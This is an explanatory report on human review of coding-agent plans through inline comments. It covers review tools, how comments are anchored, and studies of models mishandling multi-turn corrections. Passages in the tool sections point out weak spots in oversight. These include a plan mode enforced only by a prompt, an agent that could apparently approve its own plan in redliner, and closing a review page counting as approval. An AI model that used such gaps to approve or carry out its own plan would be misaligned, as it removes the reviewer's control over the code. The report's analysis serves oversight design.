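# Human review of AI agent plans through inline comments

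## What does it mean to review an agent's plan with inline comments?

Reviewing an agent's plan with inline comments means reading the code changes that a coding agent proposes and attaching corrections to the passages that are wrong, before the agent changes anything. A coding agent is a language model combined with a program that lets it read a code repository (a project's files and their history), edit those files and run commands by itself. Earlier coding assistants completed a line or answered a question, and the developer put the pieces together. An agent takes a request in ordinary language, searches the repository on its own and may change many files before the developer looks at any of them.

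A developer can ask an agent for a plan, a written proposal of what it will change and how, before it edits any code. In plan mode, the agent may read and propose changes but not edit until a person approves. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a study of plan review, distinguishes the request, which states the change the developer wants, from the plan, which proposes how the agent intends to make it, and from the resulting code, which records what the agent actually changed. A person checks the plan and the agent then works from it as a long, detailed instruction, so any error the person misses becomes part of the agent's instructions.

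### Plans, diffs and plan mode

*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what plans look like. A search of 36,710 open-source projects in May 2026 found 85 plans that developers had saved in the folders for Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini. The plans averaged 178 lines and 876 words, and the longest ran to 901 lines. Of the 85, 54 had sections on implementation steps, 46 on the files and places to change, and 40 on tests or other checks. Only ten projects had any such plans, and one project supplied 66 of them, nearly all from a single developer, so the figures reflect one person's habits about as much as they reflect plans in general. A sample plan in Anthropic's training material for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, similarly covers the files that change, the order of work and the risks, and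 ends with a "Proof" section for the tests and the screenshot that will show the work is done.

A diff comes after the plan and lists the lines that a code change adds and removes in each file. It is exact, whereas a plan describes work that does not exist yet and can be vague or mistaken about the repository. But a diff does not include the reasons for the change, so a reader has to infer its purpose from the altered lines.

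Tools differ in how strictly they limit an agent to proposing changes. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a mode that restricts the company's terminal agent to a subset of its tools, so it can search and read files but can modify only its own plans. The system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) instead assigns planning to a separate sub-agent, which never receives the definitions of the tools that write files. Its designers had first tried a plan mode that could be switched on and off, but the agent sometimes failed to leave it and someone had to intervene manually.

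Claude Code has relied on a softer restriction. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, found that the model still had access to the file-editing tools during planning. As far as he could tell, the only restriction was a short prompt forbidding edits, with reminders at intervals. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code blocks edits to the source until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The documentation also states that users have to choose planning. Sessions now start by default in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the person, so a developer who keeps the default may see nothing until the edits have been made.

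### One request, from prompt to diff

Karakeep is an open-source bookmark manager, and one of its open requests is for a recoverable delete. A deleted bookmark would disappear from views and search and go to a trash folder, where its owner could restore it or remove it permanently. Felder and colleagues used this request as a task in their experiment. The plan and faults that follow are invented to illustrate how such a request might proceed.

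The developer switches to plan mode and types the request. The agent looks for the code that deletes a bookmark, reads the database definitions, traces how the interface calls the server, and writes a plan:

1. Add a column to the bookmarks table that holds the time of deletion.
2. Change the delete operation so that it fills in this column and keeps the row.
3. Hide bookmarks with a deletion time from all list views.
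4. Add a Trash page with "Restore" and "Delete permanently" buttons.
5. Test that a restored bookmark reappears in its list.

The plan reads well but overlooks search. Karakeep's search is a separate system from its database, and the third step covers only the list views, so a user who searches could still find bookmarks from the trash. This is the first point at which a person can comment. The reviewer selects the words "all list views" and writes: "Search has to leave these out as well. Add a test for that." The agent returns a revised plan with a step for the search index and a sixth step for the test. Each cycle of comments and revision is called a review round, and there can be several.

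The reviewer then approves the plan. It makes sense to call this authorisation, because accepting a plan also gives the agent permission to carry it out. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the first of the usual options approves the plan and puts the session into auto mode, another has the person review each edit, and a third sends the agent back to plan further. A developer who chooses the first option may not have to make another decision before the code is written.

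The agent now edits the files, and the diff shows what it did. Suppose the new function behind the "Restore" button checks that the user has logged in but not that the bookmark belongs to that user. The plan didn't mention checking ownership, so the fault exists only in the code. The reviewer can now comment on the line of the diff where the check ought to be. In the desktop app for Codex, OpenAI's agent, clicking a row of the diff opens a place for feedback, which then becomes part of the agent's next turn, according to OpenAI's *Best practices*. The Claude Code extension for the editor VS Code lets users review both the plan and the edits. According to Anthropic's guide to the extension, the plan opens as a document that takes inline comments, and users who choose to approve edits by hand get a side-by-side view of each proposed edit, which they can accept, reject or answer with a different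 instruction.

### Four steps that must all succeed

A comment is useful only if it changes the result. In this report, oversight has four steps. The reviewer notices a fault, the reviewer tells the agent exactly what and where it is, the agent acts on the comment, and someone can check that it did. This breakdown is the report's own, and its purpose is to sort evidence from very different tools and experiments by the step it concerns.

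A fault is corrected and confirmed only if all four steps succeed, so their success rates multiply. In a made-up example where each step succeeds 90 percent of the time and the steps are, unrealistically, independent, about 66 percent of faults are corrected and confirmed (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Perfect communication in the second step would raise that to 73 percent. If the reviewer notices only half the faults, the figure falls to 36 percent, and perfect communication raises it to about 41 percent. Even if every later step were perfect, it could not exceed 50 percent.

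Inline comments most directly affect the second step. In a chat, the reviewer has to describe the location in words, and the agent has to work out which passage they mean. One developer whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had plans with several numbered lists that each started at 1, so "step 2" could refer to several different items. In *ai-review*, Franklin has the same complaint about plans that appear in a terminal, which are hard to review in detail and don't let him highlight a line to leave feedback on it. An inline comment has an anchor, such as the quoted words or a line range, that identifies the passage. The reviewer still has to word the correction well, because "this is wrong" is a poor correction even when it is attached to the right sentence.

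Inline comments probably also help once the plan has been revised, because each one is tied to a passage and the reviewer can use them as a list of things to check. Being able to comment seems less likely to help reviewers notice a fault in the first place, unless it gets them to read more slowly.

### Older forms of the same practice

Comments pinned to a passage are much older than coding agents. In *Issues in the Design of Computer Support for Co-authoring and Commenting* (1990), Neuwirth, Kaufer and colleagues described the PREP ("work in preparation") editor, which they were developing at Carnegie Mellon University to study how co-authors and commenters work on a draft. Ten years later, the feature was part of ordinary office software. *Using Web Annotations for Asynchronous Collaboration Around Documents* (2000) followed a large development team in which about 450 people wrote 9,000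 shared annotations on about 1,250 documents over ten months.

Programmers reviewed code in meetings before they used inline comments. In 1976 Michael Fagan formalised the code inspection, in which a group went through a program line by line in long sessions. Inspections found defects, but they were slow and everyone had to be present, so many organisations moved to lighter review supported by software. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied this lighter review at Microsoft, where more than 40,000 developers had used a tool called CodeFlow. It shows the diff of a proposed change, and a reviewer can highlight part of the code and write a comment there, which others can reply to in a thread. The review panels of today's coding agents work in much the same way.

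In a survey of 873 programmers, 44 percent put finding defects first among their reasons for reviewing code, more than chose any other reason. But when Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from real reviews by hand, only 14 percent concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors. Comments on tidiness, readability and good practice made up 29 percent, and the next largest group was questions and answers about the purpose of the change. Reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and survey respondents rated finding defects as the task that requires the most understanding. Reviewers who already knew the files wrote deeper comments and found subtler problems.

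CodeFlow's users could already point at any line, so the second of the four steps was easy for them, but they had trouble with the first. People reviewing plans may have the same trouble. A plan should help somewhat, because it explains a change before the reader sees the code, but it doesn't supply knowledge of the repository. The developers whom Felder and colleagues interviewed often checked whether the agent had understood the request without settling whether the proposal would work.

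The comparison fails in one respect, because an agent is expected to respond to a comment by revising its plan. A comment on a colleague's code starts a conversation, and Microsoft's reviewers quite often went to ask the author in person. A reviewer who asks an agent "Why a new table?" may only want a good answer, but the agent may treat the question as a request to remove the table.

### Why the plan became a place to review

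Small changes rarely need a plan. Some of the developers in the same interviews sent them straight to the agent because planning would only slow them down. Planning becomes more useful as tasks get larger. One developer recalled early attempts without a plan that ended in "a huge changeset that I cannot review", and another said planning is worth more on larger features because there is more to be uncertain about. If the agent misreads the request and nobody sees what it intends to do, the mistake comes to light only at the end, when a lot of code may depend on it. A developer could watch the agent work and interrupt it, but earlier interview research cited by Felder and colleagues found that developers rarely do so. That leaves review before the agent starts or after it finishes.

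Correcting an agent's course before it starts takes less work than doing so afterward, at least for faults that a plan can reveal. Anthropic's training material argues that a change at the planning stage still only means editing a document. Toolmakers' announcements also connect plans with longer work. When Cursor introduced its plan mode in October 2025, Smith's *Introducing Plan Mode* presented it together with the ability to "run longer agents". That November, GitHub (2025) brought Copilot's plan mode to three more programming environments and promised no code changes before approval. In May 2026, Kang (2026) described a planning agent for Microsoft's Visual Studio with the same promise.

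Toolmakers disagree about whether this needs its own mode. Ronacher noted in December 2025 that the agent Amp was dropping its plan mode and that another agent, pi, had never had one. He preferred to have the agent write the plan in an ordinary file, which he could open in his editor, correct and argue over before any code changed. He was still reading and correcting plans, so the disagreement is more about the interface than about review.

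Some users wrote inline comments on agents' plans before their tools had a feature for it. One developer interviewed for *WAYPOINT* would type comments directly into the plan document and then tell the agent to "check my comments". Google (2025) built a similar feature into Antigravity, its platform for coding agents. Users can leave feedback directly on an implementation plan, "similar to commenting on a doc", while the agent continues working.

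## How does a comment on a passage reach the agent?

A developer can type comments into a plan file and tell the agent to look for them, but review tools now automate this process. The tool gets the plan before the agent acts on it, shows it to a person, and records each comment with the words it refers to. The agent can use comments and highlights only as text in the model's input, so the tool converts them to text and adds them there.

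### From the agent to the reviewer's screen

Plannotator is an open-source review tool that works with several coding agents. Its *Plan review* describes how it was first connected to Claude Code. When the agent finishes planning, it calls a tool named ExitPlanMode to submit the plan for approval. This call triggers Plannotator's hook, a command that the agent's software runs automatically when a certain event occurs. The hook sends the plan's text to a small server on the developer's computer, and the server opens it as a formatted page in the browser.

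Codex has no equivalent event to intercept, so Plannotator uses a hook that runs when the agent ends its turn. The hook reads the session record and picks out the latest plan. The plan has therefore already appeared in the session when the review opens. If the reviewer asks for changes, the hook returns the feedback and Codex continues the same turn. The review page opens again only if the revised plan is different.

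*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) relies on the agent to start the review. The agent follows a set of instruction files to launch a local server, submit a proposal and collect the reviewer's answer. Any agent that can follow written instructions can use the system without changes to its own code. However, the review depends on the agent following those instructions, whereas a hook runs automatically. PFigs's *redliner* provides the simplest arrangement. The developer runs a command with the name of the plan file, and the plan opens in a browser with a place for comments on each line.

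The reviewer starts by selecting a passage in the plan. Plannotator's *Add Annotations and Send Feedback* lists five actions: mark the text for deletion, comment on it, attach a ready-made label such as a reminder about tests, mark it as good, or write a global comment about the whole plan. There are no buttons for replacing or inserting text, but the reviewer can ask for either in a comment or make the change in a built-in editor, in which case Plannotator sends the agent a diff of the edits. AgentClick emphasizes direct editing more. It shows each step as a card, labelled as a tool call, a file operation or some other type, and the reviewer can reword, reorder or remove the cards.

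Editing the plan leaves the agent less to interpret, but the reviewer has to know the right text. A reviewer can instead point out a problem in a comment and leave the solution to the agent, which has usually read more of the repository.

The tool holds comments until the reviewer sends them as a batch. If it sent each comment immediately, the agent might rewrite the plan after the first, and the reviewer would be commenting on text that no longer existed. Plannotator saves drafts in the meantime and lets the reviewer read the message before sending it.

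### Three comments on a bookmark plan

Suppose the agent had written a two-phase plan for Karakeep's recoverable delete. The plan is invented, and the numbers on the left are line numbers in the file.

```
 1  # Recoverable delete for bookmarks
 2
 3  ## Phase 1: Data and server
 4  1. Add a deletedAt column to the bookmarks table.
 5  2. Make delete fill in deletedAt and keep the row.
 6  3. Add a restore operation that clears deletedAt.
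 7
 8  ## Phase 2: Interface
 9  1. Add a Trash page that lists deleted bookmarks.
10  2. Add a "Restore" button to each bookmark in the trash.
11  3. Empty the trash automatically after 30 days.
```

The reviewer has three objections. Deleted bookmarks will still turn up in search, the plan has no way to delete a bookmark permanently, and nobody asked for the trash to empty automatically. In a chat, the reviewer might write the last objection as "drop step 3", but the plan has two step 3s, and the other is the restore operation, without which the feature is pointless. Writing "step 3 of phase 2" would avoid the ambiguity, but the reviewer would have to remember to include the phase every time they mentioned a step.

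With a review tool, the reviewer selects "keep the row" on line 5 and writes a comment, selects the start of line 10 and asks for an insertion, and marks line 11 for deletion. The agent might then receive this:

```
# Changes requested to the plan

1. Line 5, comment
   Selected text: "keep the row"
   Take the bookmark out of the search index as well.

2. Line 10, comment
   Selected text: "Add a "Restore" button"
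   After this step, add a "Delete permanently" button
   that asks for confirmation.

3. Line 11, delete
   Selected text: "Empty the trash automatically after 30 days."
```

The layout is invented too, but the message contains the same elements that Plannotator exports: the selected text, the comment or requested deletion, and line information where available. A patient person could type all of this by hand, but the tool copies the location exactly for every comment.

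The agent revises the plan and submits it again. Plannotator saves each version, so it can show the reviewer what has changed since the last one, either as a formatted page or as a plain diff. Here the plain diff, with the unchanged lines left out, would look like this:

```
+ 3. Remove the deleted bookmark from the search index.
- 3. Add a restore operation that clears deletedAt.
+ 4. Add a restore operation that clears deletedAt.
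- 3. Empty the trash automatically after 30 days.
+ 3. Add a "Delete permanently" button that asks for confirmation.
```

The agent has acted on all three comments. The second and third lines show only that the restore step has a new number, but they bring the reviewer back to that step, which now has a fault. The agent will remove deleted bookmarks from the search index and never add them back, so a restored bookmark will be missing from search. The first comment required changes in two places, but its anchor covered only one. The reviewer can comment on the changed block in the formatted view and send a second round of comments.

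Comparing versions also helps catch cases where the comments never reach the agent. According to Plannotator's release notes, a bug that has since been fixed caused Claude Code to silently ignore the feedback when a reviewer requested changes. A reviewer who had sent comments would have had no reason to suspect a problem until the next version came back without the requested changes.

Comments can also be lost if the reviewer approves the plan while some are still waiting to be sent. Some agents accept notes with an approval, which suits remarks that needn't delay the work. Others cannot receive them, so Plannotator shows a warning before discarding any. Plannotator's optional built-in terminal starts a new agent, and feedback sent while the terminal is running goes to that agent instead of the one that wrote the plan.

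### What happens to an anchor when the text changes

redliner stores each comment as a record with the path of the file, a line number, the text of the comment and its status. Line numbers are compact and unambiguous, but they hold only for one version of the file. Suppose the agent works through the three bookmark comments in order and edits the file as it goes. The first comment adds a line to phase 1 and pushes everything below it down by one. Line 11 is now the "Restore" button. An agent that looks up line 11 at this point, to carry out the deletion, removes the wrong step. It can avoid the mistake by finding all three passages before it edits anything, or by working from the bottom of the file upwards.

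Quoted text still identifies the passage after that kind of shift. Plannotator's *External annotations*, written for people who want other programs to add comments to a review, calls for the exact phrase that the comment refers to. Plannotator then generates the comment's identifier and position. But if the reviewer had selected only "deletedAt", the phrase would match three lines of the plan. And if the agent rewrites "keep the row" as "leave the record in place", the quoted phrase no longer matches anything, even though the step still means the same.

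A comment on a diff also needs to record which side of the diff it refers to, because line 40 of the old file and line 40 of the new one may be unrelated. *Local diff review for coding agents* lists the file path, line range and side of the diff among the data Plannotator stores with each comment.

A tool is more likely to find a passage again if it also saves the words around it. Redline, an add-on for the note-taking program Obsidian, takes a similar approach. When a comment loses its place, the user can reattach it, and Redline uses the saved context to find the original line and anchor the comment there again. The problem predates coding agents. Brush and colleagues wrote about the robust positioning of annotations in 2001.

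Comments can instead be attached to stable identifiers, which are permanent labels, such as "restore-button", given to each step of the plan. The agent can renumber the step, move it to another phase or reword it completely without losing the comment. This works only if the agent keeps the labels when it rewrites the plan. It may drop one, or split a labelled step in two and leave it unclear which half the comment belongs to. But software can check for a missing label more easily than it can tell whether a reworded sentence is still the same step. A label covers a whole step, so it makes sense to store the quoted words alongside it. Numbering the comments, as redliner does, helps with marking them as resolved but not with finding a passage that has moved.

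How a comment is anchored to its passage matters little in a single review round, because the agent still has the version of the plan the comment refers to and has to locate the passage only once. Anchors are more likely to fail when comments stay open over several rounds, or when the agent changes the text while the reviewer is still reading it.

### Whether the agent waits

The second of those situations is becoming more common because some tools no longer make the agent wait. Plannotator's hook originally held the call to ExitPlanMode open, so Claude Code could do nothing until the reviewer decided. Plannotator's *Claude Code*, updated in October 2026, describes this as happening only with older versions, on Windows, in non-interactive runs and with hooks that the user sets up manually. In an ordinary terminal session with version 2.1.287 or later, the agent ends its turn when the review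 opens. The developer can keep chatting with it, and the decision arrives later as a message. If the agent revises the plan in the meantime, the open page switches to the new version and keeps the comments.

If the agent doesn't wait, plan mode still blocks it from changing the code while the review is open. After approval, the agent works from the exact text that the reviewer accepted. But the hook no longer prevents edits, and Plannotator warns that the agent can start editing during the review if the developer leaves plan mode before approving.

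Antigravity goes further by letting comments reach the agent while it is working. Hou (2025), the head of its product engineering team, described the steps in *Defying Gravity*, a talk given the week the product launched. The user highlights text, writes a comment, and sends several comments together, and the agent notifies the user once it has taken them into account. Users can comment on part of an image in the same way. Hou also said that early versions of the feature were poor because little in the model's training resembled this kind of review, and that his team worked with Google's researchers to improve how the model handled it.

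If a comment arrives during execution, the agent may have to undo work. Had the reviewer of the bookmark plan objected to the 30-day rule at that stage, the agent might already have written the code for it, along with a scheduled job and a test, and would have had to remove all of it. A comment made during the work can redirect the agent, but it can't guarantee that the agent never does what the reviewer objects to. The advantage is that the agent keeps working while someone reads, which saves a lot of time if the reviewer is away for an hour and has no objections in the end.

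At launch, Antigravity's model decided whether to wait for a response to its plan before continuing. If it has no questions, Hou asked, "why should it wait?" But an agent may have no questions because it has misunderstood the request. Antigravity can now also wait for the user's approval. In Google's tutorial for version 2.0, a user types a command to request a plan, reads it and presses "Proceed". The agent skips the review only if the user has set the policy to "Always Proceed".

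With AgentClick, the agent always submits its plan at such points and does nothing further until the answer comes back. redliner's approve command fails while any comment is unresolved, but its README describes no hook that holds the agent back, and a coding agent that can run commands could presumably resolve the comments and approve the plan itself. Plannotator can add an approve button to the review of any document, but in one of the modes for connecting this review to other software, closing the page produces the same empty output as approving. The calling program then carries on as if the reviewer had agreed, unless the developer has switched on a setting that requires explicit approval.

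| Tool | How the plan reaches the reviewer | What a comment attaches to | What the agent receives | Does the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plannotator | A hook or a command opens it in the browser | Selected text, with line information where available | One Markdown message, with direct edits as a diff | Depends on the agent and its version |
| Antigravity (Google) | The agent produces it inside the app | Highlighted text or part of an image | A batch of comments, even during the work | For a requested plan, unless the user turns review off |
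| redliner (PFigs) | The developer opens the file with a command | A line number | A file of comment records to read | No hook makes it wait |
| AgentClick (Zhuang and colleagues) | The agent submits it, following its instructions | A step card | An approval, edits or a request to rewrite | Yes |

Of the four, only AgentClick comes with what its makers call an evaluation, which consists of three walkthroughs. In the one about plans, Claude Code planned the training of a small image-recognition model. In the terminal, the agent asked which software framework to use but didn't show the later steps. AgentClick displayed the whole sequence as cards. The user added an instruction to the training step about how often to save the model, and another to the execution step about keeping the graphics processor busy, and the agent followed both when it carried out the plan. The other two walkthroughs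 concerned emails. Zhuang and colleagues present all three as illustrations of what the system can do, not as a controlled user study. The walkthroughs show that an instruction on a card can reach the agent and affect its work, but without a comparison group, they don't show whether people correct plans better this way than by typing in the terminal.

### What the coding agents offer without an add-on

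Claude Code offers inline comments on plans in its VS Code extension. In the terminal, according to Anthropic, the reviewer instead describes the change in words or uses a key combination to open the plan in a text editor and correct it. The desktop app has inline comments for diffs. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the reviewer clicks a line to comment on it, submits all the comments together and receives the agent's corrections as a new diff.

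In April, Anthropic (2026) released a preview of Ultraplan, which drafted a plan in the cloud and let the developer comment on individual sections in the browser. The company has since withdrawn it, and Anthropic's *Ultraplan is no longer available* directs users to plan mode or ordinary cloud sessions.

For inline comments on diffs in the Codex app, OpenAI's *Review* recommends a follow-up message that states the reviewer's intention, such as an instruction to address the comments and keep the scope small. From the comments alone, the agent can't tell whether to fix only those lines or look for similar problems elsewhere. One way to send comments on a Codex plan to the agent is through Plannotator's end-of-turn hook.

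A terminal can support inline comments on plans. In xAI's terminal agent, the reviewer selects a line or range of lines in the plan, presses "c" and writes a comment. The reviewer can then request changes or approve the plan with the comments attached. The review appears even when the user has set the agent to approve its other actions automatically.

Developers who use GitHub's Copilot in the terminal can comment on its plans through Plannotator, an add-on whose *Open source* page lists the Copilot command-line tool as a supported agent.

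Cursor displays inline review threads on pull requests (proposed changes waiting to be merged into a project), according to its *Development environments for cloud agents*. In a post on Cursor's forum, *Inline Comments in Plan Mode (like in Google's Antigravity)*, a user asked for comments on plans and said they kept going to Antigravity to write plans because of this one feature. Another user worked around the problem by copying a chunk of the plan, pasting it into the chat as a quotation, writing a remark underneath, and repeating this for the next chunk. That user called the process "seriously tedious" but said it works.

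## Why do corrections made over a long chat go wrong?

When a user pastes quoted passages into a chat to correct them, each correction becomes another message in the transcript, the full record of what the user and the agent have written, which the model rereads at each turn. Suppose a developer works out Karakeep's recoverable delete this way. Over four messages, the developer asks for a trash folder, adds that search has to leave out deleted bookmarks, suggests emptying the trash after 30 days, and then drops that last idea. No single message states the whole request, so the agent has to piece it together from all four. The transcript also still contains the 30-day rule and anything the agent wrote while the rule applied.

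Several research groups have measured how much this matters, using simulated users and mostly short tasks with answers that software can check. None of them tested inline comments or had anyone review a plan, so their results show what can go wrong in a chat but give only indirect evidence about how much a plan document would help.

### A request that arrives in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests of language models and split each one into "shards", short statements that together give the same information. In one of the original instructions, a school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others mention his sister, his hourly rate,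 the total he wants and the melting.

A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one shard per message. The model under test isn't told that more details are coming. If it answers as soon as it has the rate and the total, it will say three hours. The last shard reveals a loss of eight snowballs an hour, which changes the right answer to five hours.

Fifteen models each went through these conversations ten times per instruction. Average performance fell from about 90 percent with the full instruction to 65 percent with the shards, a relative loss of 28 percent. The paper's results table instead averages the losses over six kinds of task, which gives 39 percent. The new wording explains little of this loss. When the researchers listed all the shards in one message, the models did about 95 percent as well as with the original text.

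Laban and colleagues used the repeated runs to separate a drop in aptitude from a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the score a model reaches in its better runs (the 90th percentile), and unreliability is the gap between that score and its score in worse runs (the 10th percentile). A model that writes a correct function in six runs out of ten and a broken one in the other four has perfect aptitude for that task and the worst possible unreliability. Spreading the instruction over several messages lowered aptitude by 16 percent on average and raised unreliability by 112 percent. For the same instruction, the best and worst runs were about 50 points apart.

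So the models could usually still do the task, but they no longer did it reliably. This makes failures hard to interpret. If an agent gets something wrong after several corrections, the corrections may have been clear, and the same messages might work on another try.

Even a short chat can cause the problem. In a smaller test with 31 instructions and two models, the loss appeared as soon as the researchers split an instruction in two, and splitting it further made little difference to reliability. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they answer, lost about as much as the other models. Reducing the randomness in the models' output helped a lot with single messages but much less with conversations, where one different word early on can change everything after it.

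Laban and colleagues suspect four causes. The models gave complete answers too early, filling the gaps with guesses. They then built on their wrong answers, which became longer and more cluttered. They relied most on the first and last messages and neglected the ones in between, so a correction in the middle of a chat could be missed. They also wrote so much that their own assumptions may have distracted them from what the user had asked for.

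Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, the two models in that test translated it about as well as when they had all of it at once, because each pair of sentences can be translated almost independently. The researchers expect problems where a new detail can change the whole answer. Comments on a plan can be of either kind. A request to rename a button affects one step, and the agent can deal with it separately. A request to keep deleted bookmarks out of search is a cross-cutting comment, one that requires changes in several parts of the plan, in this case the delete step, the restore step and the tests.

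Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain the same results differently in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They think the models can still do the tasks but misread what the user wants. When a model guesses wrong, the simulated user never objects and gives the next detail, which the model can take as a sign that it guessed right. The researchers argue that larger models won't solve this, because the conversation lacks the information needed to tell what the user means.

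That seems too strong for problems like the snowballs, where the user has supplied every detail by the last message and the models do well when given the same details in a list. The point about silence is more useful for plan review. If a reviewer comments on only three steps, the agent may treat the others as settled, whether or not the reviewer read them.

### What the agent has already written

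The agent's own replies make up a large part of most transcripts. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) reran the sharded maths problems with the model's earlier replies removed but the user's messages kept, and this recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the failures they inspected, a detail the model had invented early on carried through to the final answer. In one case, flawed reasoning persisted for several turns until the model concluded that the problem was impossible.

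The same problem appeared in real conversations with chatbots. One user asked for code based on UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a simple map, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming a different method. The model switched to t-SNE but kept a setting from its earlier UMAP code, which introduced a bug. When its earlier reply was removed from the conversation, the model wrote correct code.

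Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. Using a language model as a classifier, they found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or about 14 percent. For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The pollution disappeared every time. This is good evidence that length alone isn't the cause, but it is weaker evidence for other conclusions than it seems, because a model can't copy a setting from a reply that has been removed.

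Deleting the agent's replies wouldn't work for plan review, because the plan is one of those replies. A comment on the words "keep the row" is useless to an agent that can't see the step. The same problem occurs in ordinary chats, where a user who writes that "the second one is not working" is referring to an earlier reply. Quality fell substantially when the researchers deleted the whole history. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies worked better than deletion and often matched or beat the full text. For a plan, the nearest equivalent would be to keep the current version in view and drop the older ones.

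### When the user changes their mind

The shards only add information, whereas a correction often replaces something. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Intent-Eval to test this in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. They inserted a short exchange about one requirement into each of 414 sharded tasks. In their main example, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. After the user mentions the four bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways.

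| What the user does next | Right answer in the example | Average accuracy on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on with the remaining details | $300 | 55.4% |
| Asks two questions about the number of bags | $300 | 51.0% |
| Proposes 2 bags, then accepts the change | $150 | 49.9% |
| Proposes 2 bags, then rejects the change | $300 | 47.4% |

The averages cover eight models, which scored 91.7 percent when given the whole task in one message with no proposal. Most of the loss therefore comes from spreading the task over several messages, and the rejected proposal lowers the score by another eight points.

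A user who proposes two bags and then writes "Ignore that revision" still wants what they originally asked for. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra errors to "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, in which the model treats something as a current requirement because it came up in the conversation. They examined 748 cases in which a model solved a task without the interruption but failed it after a rejection. In 446 of them, about 60 percent, the reply contained the rejected content. One problem asked how much more Jairus earns than Jenny if each completes 20 tasks, at 80 cents per task for Jairus and 50 for Jenny. The user suggested 90 cents for Jairus, then rejected the change. GPT-5.6 Luna used 90 cents anyway and answered $8 instead of $6.

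Models also made the opposite mistake and kept a requirement the user had replaced. The old requirement appeared in 31 percent of the new failures after an accepted change. In four models, four rounds of proposing and rejecting a change lowered accuracy by about 21 points on average, compared with 8 points for four rounds of questions that changed nothing.

Rejected ideas lowered accuracy even within a single message. When the researchers added a proposal and its rejection to the end of the complete task, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 84.2 percent. Putting everything in one message is therefore not quite enough if the message still includes ideas that no longer apply.

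Training can at least partly fix the problem. Chen and colleagues trained four smaller models to respond to the full conversation as they would to a single message stating the current task, and average accuracy rose from 40 to 51 percent.

The exact size of these effects is doubtful. The proposals are abrupt and concern one detail each, which isn't how most people revise a request. Also, five of the eight models, though quite different from one another, scored between 42 and 43 percent on the split database tasks, compared with 92 to 99 percent on the full versions. The way the researchers split or scored those tasks may have capped the scores, in which case the fall from 91.7 to 55.4 percent overstates the difficulty. A cap would have less effect on the comparison between a rejected proposal and no proposal, because both use the same split tasks.

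### Fixing one thing and breaking another

In software, a correction can succeed and still break something that already worked. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, using 542 short Python tasks, each developed over eight turns. After the first version, the user asked for input checks, support for more kinds of input, a cache that stores results for reuse, and four further changes. Each request required the model to preserve what was already there, and the researchers reran the task's original tests after every turn. By the end, 40 to 73 percent of the tasks had lost working behaviour, depending on the model.

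Four of the researchers classified 384 failures by hand and attributed 56 percent to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, and 21 percent to lost context. The most common fault was a new input check that rejected inputs the original task allowed. An agent can make this mistake even when it can see every requirement, so stating the requirements more clearly wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

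The percentages themselves are a poor guide to current agents. The strongest of the six models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and each task was to write a single function without running any tests. Today's coding agents routinely run a project's tests and can fix what they break before the developer sees it.

### Recent coding agents lose much less

Intent-Eval includes code tasks in which the change is to rename the function, and some strong models lost little accuracy on them. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96 percent when the task came in a single message, 93 percent when it was split over several and 85 percent after a rejected change. DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 98, 95 and 93 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in conversational coding may have helped, but it hasn't helped every recent model equally. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88 percent on the split tasks but only 58 percent when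 the user added two questions that changed nothing.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) used larger tasks than renaming a function. They took 50 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects with tests that a fix has to pass. They turned these into conversations that end with the original task, so the original tests still apply. Before that, the user holds back some details, gets others wrong and corrects them later, and starts out with related but different tasks. Each of these happens twice, over as many as seven messages.

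GPT 5.5 solved 86 percent of the problems from a single message and 80 percent at the end of these conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86 to 84 percent, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so GPT 5.5 solved three fewer problems and Gemini one fewer, and differences that small could be chance. Kimi K2.6 fell further, from 86 to 72 percent.

GPT 5.1 fell from 72 percent to zero, and two other models also fell to zero. The experiment's limits probably explain this more than any failure to understand the user. The researchers allowed most agents 100 tool calls per message, for actions such as searching, editing files and running code, and GPT 5.1 used them all. In these tasks, agents used most of their calls to look through the repository, and fewer than 4 in 100 calls ran any code. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 hit the limit more easily, so the researchers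 gave them 200 calls.

Performance also depended on the kind of change. When the user only corrected details, GPT 5.5 solved 90 percent of the repository problems, slightly more than it solved from a single message, and its accuracy on school maths fell from 99 to 97 percent. When the user switched from one task to another, its maths accuracy fell to 87.5 percent. Comments on a plan mostly correct details and rarely replace the whole task, so they resemble the easier case.

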